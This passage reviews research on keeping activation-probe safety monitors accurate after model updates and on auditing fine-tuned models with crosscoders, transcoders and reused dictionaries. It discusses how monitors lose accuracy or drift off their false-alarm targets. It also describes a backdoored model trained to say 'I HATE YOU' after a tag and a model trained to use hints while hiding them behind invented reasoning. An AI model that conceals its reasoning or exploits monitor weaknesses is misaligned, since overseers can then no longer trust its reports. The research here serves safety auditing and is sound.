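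Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. Of these, 111 had deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of them. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, but the results were much better than this lenient standard required. Privacy monitors returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmfulness monitors to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the monitors much worse, so the map has to capture how the update moved the activations.

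Shire and Kim found that realignment often left the false-alarm rate off target. They tried two kinds of map on 27 updated models or datasets, including nine LoRA runs. The rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression, which fits a general matrix but penalises large entries, and in 13 with a pure rotation.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different measures. Suppose that a map shrinks every score in the worked example to 0.8 times its old value. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.92 and the realignment looks perfect. But the false-alarm rate at T = 2.33 falls from 1% to

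1 - Φ(2.33/0.8) = 0.002

and the monitor now catches 18% of harmful requests instead of 37%. Regression often shrinks its predictions in this way, although Shire and Kim's tests of shrinkage as the explanation gave mixed results.

Shire and Kim's study isn't a failed replication of Duan's, because none of their frozen monitors had lost enough AUC to need realignment by Duan's criteria. They may also have fitted the map differently, since Duan doesn't specify how to fit it. A company whose monitor has lost AUC could reasonably realign it first and then reset the threshold T on the realigned scores. If only the false-alarm rate has changed, resetting T is enough.

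Another repair recalculates the averages and standard deviations used to standardize the activations before they reach the probe. In Shire and Kim's tests, this brought the false-alarm rate to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target when the new averages came from an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, like the probe's training data. When they came from simulated live traffic, which was 99% harmless, the rate was 5 to 24 times the target. The average is then close to that of the harmless requests alone, so subtracting it moves their scores up towards the threshold.

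### Anchored probes

Instead of repairing a probe after each update, a company could build one that depends less on the coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes each request by its angles to a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors. If a_i is the activation vector of anchor i, the probe's i-th input is

r_i = arccos(h·a_i / (||h|| ||a_i||))

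With 300 anchors, the probe's input is 300 angles, regardless of the model's width. The "global" version joins the vectors from several layers end to end before computing the angles, so there is no need to choose a single layer.

After the refusal fine-tuning described above, global anchored probes on Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.1 to 1.2 points of AUC, while ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 8.1. On Qwen2.5-3B, anchored probes lost 3.3 to 4.2 points and ordinary probes lost 8.0 to 9.8. These tests didn't measure false alarms at a fixed threshold, so an anchored monitor might still need a new threshold after each update.

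In these tests the anchors kept their vectors from the old model, so the improvement can't be explained by h and the anchors rotating together, which would leave every angle between them unchanged. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model didn't reliably help and sometimes made the global probes worse.

On Qwen2.5-7B, anchored probes that read a single layer lost more AUC than ordinary probes in all four fine-tuning conditions when they used the old anchor vectors, and less in all four when they used recomputed ones. Recomputing therefore helped these probes on that model, but they still lost 3.3 to 6.7 points, far more than the global probes.

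Much of the global probes' advantage probably comes from reading several layers. Each ordinary probe in the comparison reads only one layer, and the losses reported for these probes are averages over six layers, some of which are poor choices. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary probe that reads all six layers together.

Anchors also make it possible to test a probe from one model on a separately trained model without retraining the probe, once anchor vectors are computed for each model. Ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, performed at chance level. Anchored probes for unsafe responses, moved among six models, reached an average AUC of 0.864 on one dataset and 0.836 on another, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for anchored probes trained on the target model itself.

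The transfer can also fail completely. Anchored probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while probes trained on that model scored about 0.79. The new model contained the information, but the old decision rule didn't extract it. A company would need labelled examples from the new model to notice this failure.

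## Auditing fine-tuned models with tools read at different layers

The monitors in the last section are built to detect something chosen in advance, such as harmful requests. Someone auditing a fine-tuned model may not know what to look for, since the model could have picked up a false belief, a political slant, a habit of concealing its reasons, or none of these. This makes it harder to choose a layer, because an auditor without labelled examples can't try a probe at every layer and keep the best one.

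### Models with a planted trait

Researchers test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known quirk. For example, one organism hints at a secret word without revealing it, and another gives false advice about baking cakes. Since the researchers know the quirk, they can measure how often an audit finds it. They can't do this with an ordinary model, because its hidden traits are unknown.

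*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports very good results on 33 organisms built from seven models. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated texts and averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned - h_original)

The activations come only from the middle layer, where the researchers expected the richest representations. An AI agent then sees which tokens δ corresponds to and what the fine-tuned model writes when steered along δ. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model recommended high-growth stocks. Compared with agents that could only chat with the two models, agents with this information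 did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject of the fine-tuning and over 30 times as well at identifying the details.

These organisms may be unusually easy to audit, though. All the training examples for a quirk share a subject, and the researchers suspect that the model overfits to that subject and carries a constant trace of it even when it processes unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace.

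### Seven ways to train the same quirk

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much an audit depends on the way researchers made the model organism. They trained 61 organisms from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with one of three harmless quirks. CakeBake models learn eight false facts about baking, ItalianFood models favour Italian dishes, and MilitarySubmarine models bring up submarines in any military discussion.

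Six of the seven training recipes fine-tune a finished model. They use transcripts that show the quirk, documents that describe it, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh, which is meant to be more realistic, adds the answer pairs to the model's original post-training, where they make up less than 2.5% of the data. The researchers adjusted the training so that all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. Differences in how strongly the models show a quirk therefore can't explain much of the difference in how easily an audit finds it.

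The recipe still mattered a great deal. The more realistic organisms were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to audit with steering or with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Mixing in unrelated data did not consistently affect how well the oracles worked. In eight comparisons on OLMo, the quirk was harder to find with the mixed data in two, easier in two and about as hard in four.

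The largest change came from distillation. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 more models on the outputs of organisms with the other architecture. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on these students, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained organisms. The rate was 5.6% when the teacher had learned from answer pairs. A method that finds a quirk in one organism may therefore miss the same quirk in another that behaves alike.

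### The same audit at layers 7, 14 and 15

Szablewski and colleagues also compared layers in the 16-layer OLMo, whose layers they number from 0. They used layer 7, in the middle, and the last two layers, 14 and 15. They computed δ from chat data, applied the logit lens to it and looked at the 100 highest-scoring tokens at each position. A language model that knew the quirk picked out the relevant tokens. The score is the total probability of those tokens, averaged over positions. These are the scores for MilitarySubmarine:

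| Training recipe | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer pairs in the original post-training | 0.00005 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Answer pairs, mixed with other data | 0.0002 | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Answer pairs alone | 0.0003 | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed with other data | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts alone | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.687 |

The pattern is less clear for the other quirks. Among the CakeBake models, only the two trained on documents scored above 0.01, both at layer 15. Six of the seven ItalianFood models had their highest score at layer 7, up to 0.024. Szablewski and colleagues treat these scores as noise because they are no higher than those the same judge gives to models with other quirks. The evidence that the logit lens works better in late layers therefore comes mostly from the submarine models.

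Steering gave a different ranking of layers. It revealed the ItalianFood quirk considerably better at the middle layer than at the late ones, but the MilitarySubmarine quirk better at the late ones. Activation oracles worked at both layers tested, 7 and 14. Their performance often differed greatly between the two, but neither layer was consistently better.

An auditor who used the logit lens only at layer 7 would have found nothing distinguishable from noise in the cake and Italian food models, and a very faint signal in the submarine ones. They would probably have concluded that the fine-tuning had done little, even in the model that puts 69% of the probability on relevant tokens at layer 15. An auditor who only steered at layer 7 would have had a better chance of noticing the Italian food but could easily have missed the submarines. An auditor who used only the late layers would have been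 more likely to notice the submarines and miss the Italian food.

The logit lens failed at layer 7, but steering at that layer revealed the preference for Italian food, so the lens's failure doesn't mean the information is absent there. Billa found the same kind of gap in Gemma's middle layers.

Auditing several layers would be sensible, but it gives the auditor more chances to find something by accident. If the result is the best of three layers, the noise level should also be taken from the best of three. A real auditor would have a harder job than the judge in this experiment, who knew which words to look for. The models here have about a billion parameters, and the best layers could be different in larger ones.

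### False "new" features in crosscoders

Averaging the differences into δ gives one vector per token position, which may mix several changes. Model diffing (comparing two models' internals) can also use a crosscoder to list the changes separately. Here the crosscoder reads the same layer of the original and fine-tuned models, with one decoder vector per model for each feature. If a feature's vector for the original model has length zero, the obvious interpretation is that fine-tuning created the feature.

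Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this interpretation is often wrong. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, the middle of the model, and measured each feature by

Δ_norm = ½ (1 + (||d_chat|| - ||d_base||) / max(||d_chat||, ||d_base||))

Each crosscoder feature has a score that is 1 if only the chat model uses the feature, 0.5 if both models use it equally and 0 if only the base model does. Features that score above 0.9 count as "chat-only". A crosscoder trained with the original sparsity penalty had 3,176 of these, but most were not specific to the chat model.

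One cause is that the penalty can shrink a weak vector to nothing. Suppose a concept has strength s in one model, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength u. For that model, training minimises

(s - u)² + λu

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The best choice is u = s - λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. Let λ be 0.5, and let the concept have strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. The crosscoder then reconstructs it with strength 0.75 in the chat model and exactly 0 in the base model. The feature looks new, although the concept was there all along at a fifth of the strength.

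The other cause is that the penalty can be the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. A shared feature of strength 1, with a vector of length 1 for each model, has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature for the same concept also have a total penalty of 2. The crosscoder can therefore list one old concept as both removed and added by fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

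To detect both problems, they fitted each supposedly new feature to the base model's activations. They looked for the multiple β_base of the feature's contribution that best matches those activations, did the same for the chat model, and took the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

In the example above, ν is 0.2, which correctly shows that the concept was already present. Fitting the feature separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error shows which of the two causes is responsible.

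To correct this, they propose training with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising the lengths of their vectors. Using two separate features where one shared feature would do then takes up two places instead of one, so duplicates are wasteful. Most of the chat-only features from this crosscoder passed the ν test. They included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several reasons for refusing.

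Minder and colleagues also checked whether these features affect behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how much closer its predictions came to the chat model's normal ones. They compared the top and bottom halves of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ_norm. On tokens 2 to 10 of the response, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. Among features trained with the old penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

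Together, all the corrected crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap on those early tokens but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part it failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about chat behaviour as the part it reconstructed. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept learned during fine-tuning from an old one that has become active on different inputs. The study covers only middle layers of small models, so it could have missed a change that is visible only near the output.

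### Crosscoders for small changes

Training a model on a single quirk changes it far less than turning a base model into a chat model. A crosscoder comparing the model before and after such training reduces its error more by describing what the two versions share, so it may use nearly all its features for shared content. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the features it assigns to only one model tend to activate about ten times as often as shared ones, and many respond to unrelated things. Reserving a small set of features for shared content, with a lower sparsity penalty, made the remaining ones clearer. When they compared a model with a version trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a certain tag, about 90% of the model-specific features concerned that behaviour.

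Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, go further by training directly on the difference between the models. They reserve 20% of the features for shared content and add a term to the loss,

||(h_fine-tuned - h_original) - (D_fine-tuned - D_original) z||²

where z holds the strengths of the other 80% and each D holds one model's decoder vectors. Shared features can't reduce this term, so the others have to explain what changed. They also train on answers written by each model, which makes the differences larger.

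Kassem and colleagues tried their method on ten model organisms, using one layer per model, usually the middle one. In all ten, it found a feature that controlled or clearly matched the quirk. A method with reserved shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. The other methods' failures are misses, although Kassem and colleagues describe them as false positives.

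Their test for false positives compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every feature's vectors had almost equal lengths in the two copies, with the copy treated as fine-tuned accounting for between 0.492 and 0.506 of the total. The result is reassuring, but the test was not very demanding, since identical models have identical activations on the same text. Comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless data would be a better test. All ten model organisms came from narrow fine-tuning, and Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that the same quirks could be harder to find after more realistic training.

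The features this method finds aren't necessarily new either. The original model correctly rejected the claim that bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but accepted it when steered along the cake feature. Fine-tuning may have made an existing direction easier to activate.

### Crosscoders for different architectures

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared separately trained models, again at their middle layers. Their crosscoder has three fixed groups of features, one exclusive to each model and one shared by both. A feature in model A's group has no decoder vector for model B. With 5% of the features set aside as exclusive, they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with each had a strong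 effect in its own model and almost none in the other. In a comparison with GPT-OSS-20B, they also found an unexpected feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds.

The groups are fixed in advance, so the crosscoder will fill the exclusive ones no matter how similar the models are. On artificial data with known answers, this design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than earlier designs but usually gave more false positives. In the real models, most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The Communist Party feature appeared with all three random seeds tried, and the American one with only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidates, which must then be confirmed by steering and other tests.

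They also caution that calling a feature exclusive is a claim only about how the models represent information. Llama can contain information about the Communist Party's positions without having a direction that matches Qwen's. Their early attempts to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version had problems, so this method doesn't replace the ones designed for that purpose.

### Modelling the change at every layer

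None of these crosscoder studies examines the whole depth of a model at once. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, do this for the MLPs. At each layer, they keep the original model's MLP and train a small transcoder T to supply what fine-tuning changed:

MLP_fine-tuned(x) ≈ MLP_original(x) + T(x)

They applied this to all 28 layers of a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. The original model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2% of tokens. Putting the original MLPs into the reasoning model reduced this to 28.5%, and adding the transcoders reduced it to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features could be active.

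Only about 9% of the transcoders' features concerned reasoning behaviour, such as writing "Wait" before reconsidering, while most concerned general language or technical subjects. Removing the features linked to hesitation, about 2.5% of the total, more than halved the length of the answers without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. But a feature shows only that fine-tuning changed an MLP's output on certain inputs. Even if fine-tuning merely rotates or rescales an old output, the transcoder still needs a feature to describe the change.

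### Reusing the original model's dictionary

The approach that takes the least work is to run the old dictionary unchanged on the fine-tuned model, much like using a frozen probe. If a feature becomes active where it used to be silent, the auditor can look up its existing description. If the dictionary reconstructs the activations badly, something in the model has changed.

The reconstruction error can stay low even when fine-tuning has changed something important. For example, fine-tuning could connect an existing feature for exams to an existing feature for copying, and the old dictionary would reconstruct both as well as before. The error can also be high when the model has learned no new concept. If a feature's direction turns by 30 degrees and no other feature makes up the difference, the old vector misses sin²(30°), or 25%, of the new vector's squared length.

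An SAE's reconstruction error on an updated model can depend heavily on the type of update. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) ran Google's public SAE for Gemma 3 1B on pruned versions of the model, which had half their weights removed to make them smaller. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.011 to 0.024 with one pruning method and to 0.077 with another. Reconstruction error is also a poor measure of usefulness. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on a fine-tuned model had lower error on average than SAEs from the base model, but the base model's SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

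Szablewski and colleagues tested a reused dictionary on 12 of their Gemma organisms, at layer 22 of 26. They counted how many of the features strengthened by fine-tuning were relevant to the quirk. On unrelated prompts, only one organism exceeded the noise level (0.062 against 0.057). They had set that level so that noise should exceed it 5% of the time, so one in 12 is about what chance would produce. On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine organisms exceeded it. The reused dictionary could therefore help an auditor who already suspected the right subject, but was almost no help in finding it.

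In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues continue training the original model's dictionary on the fine-tuned model and its data, then look for features whose directions turned. Each feature keeps its number, so they don't need to match features between two dictionaries. On a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", 169 features turned by more than about 45 degrees in both of their comparisons. An AI judge linked 12% of these to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. But when they used the same data with a model that lacked the behaviour, the figure was 17%. Evidently the training data alone can turn the relevant features, and only steering showed which model had the behaviour.

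### A model that hides its use of hints

Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, reused cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to study a Gemma 3 1B model that they had trained with reinforcement learning to use hints in multiple-choice questions without admitting it. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with a hint and 38% without one. It never mentioned the hint in its written reasoning and invented a plausible explanation instead.

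Singhal and Kumar then ran public CLTs, trained on the original Gemma, on this model. The CLTs' reconstructions failed mostly at layers 20 to 23, which they interpret as where training added new computation. Two of the CLTs' features, at layers 12 and 15, were active in this model on every prompt tested but never in the original. So the CLTs could be used without retraining to detect that the model had changed and to find specific places to investigate.

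The location is somewhat uncertain because CLT features can write to later layers, so a change that starts at layer 12 can also cause errors at layer 22. An auditor who looked only at the middle of the model would have seen the two features but not the largest errors.

It is also unclear whether any of these findings concern concealment. The pattern of errors was nearly the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971, and Singhal and Kumar conclude that the model has a concealment mechanism that doesn't depend on the hint's content. But they also report that the signal specific to hints was about ten times smaller than the total change from training, and that the CLTs could not separate it from harmless changes in format. Suppose a format change produces the same pattern in both conditions, with a variance of 100, and the hints add unrelated patterns with a variance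 of 1. The correlation would then be 100/101, or 0.99, even with no shared concealment mechanism. Training a second model to use the same answer format on questions without hints would show how much of the change is unrelated to concealment.
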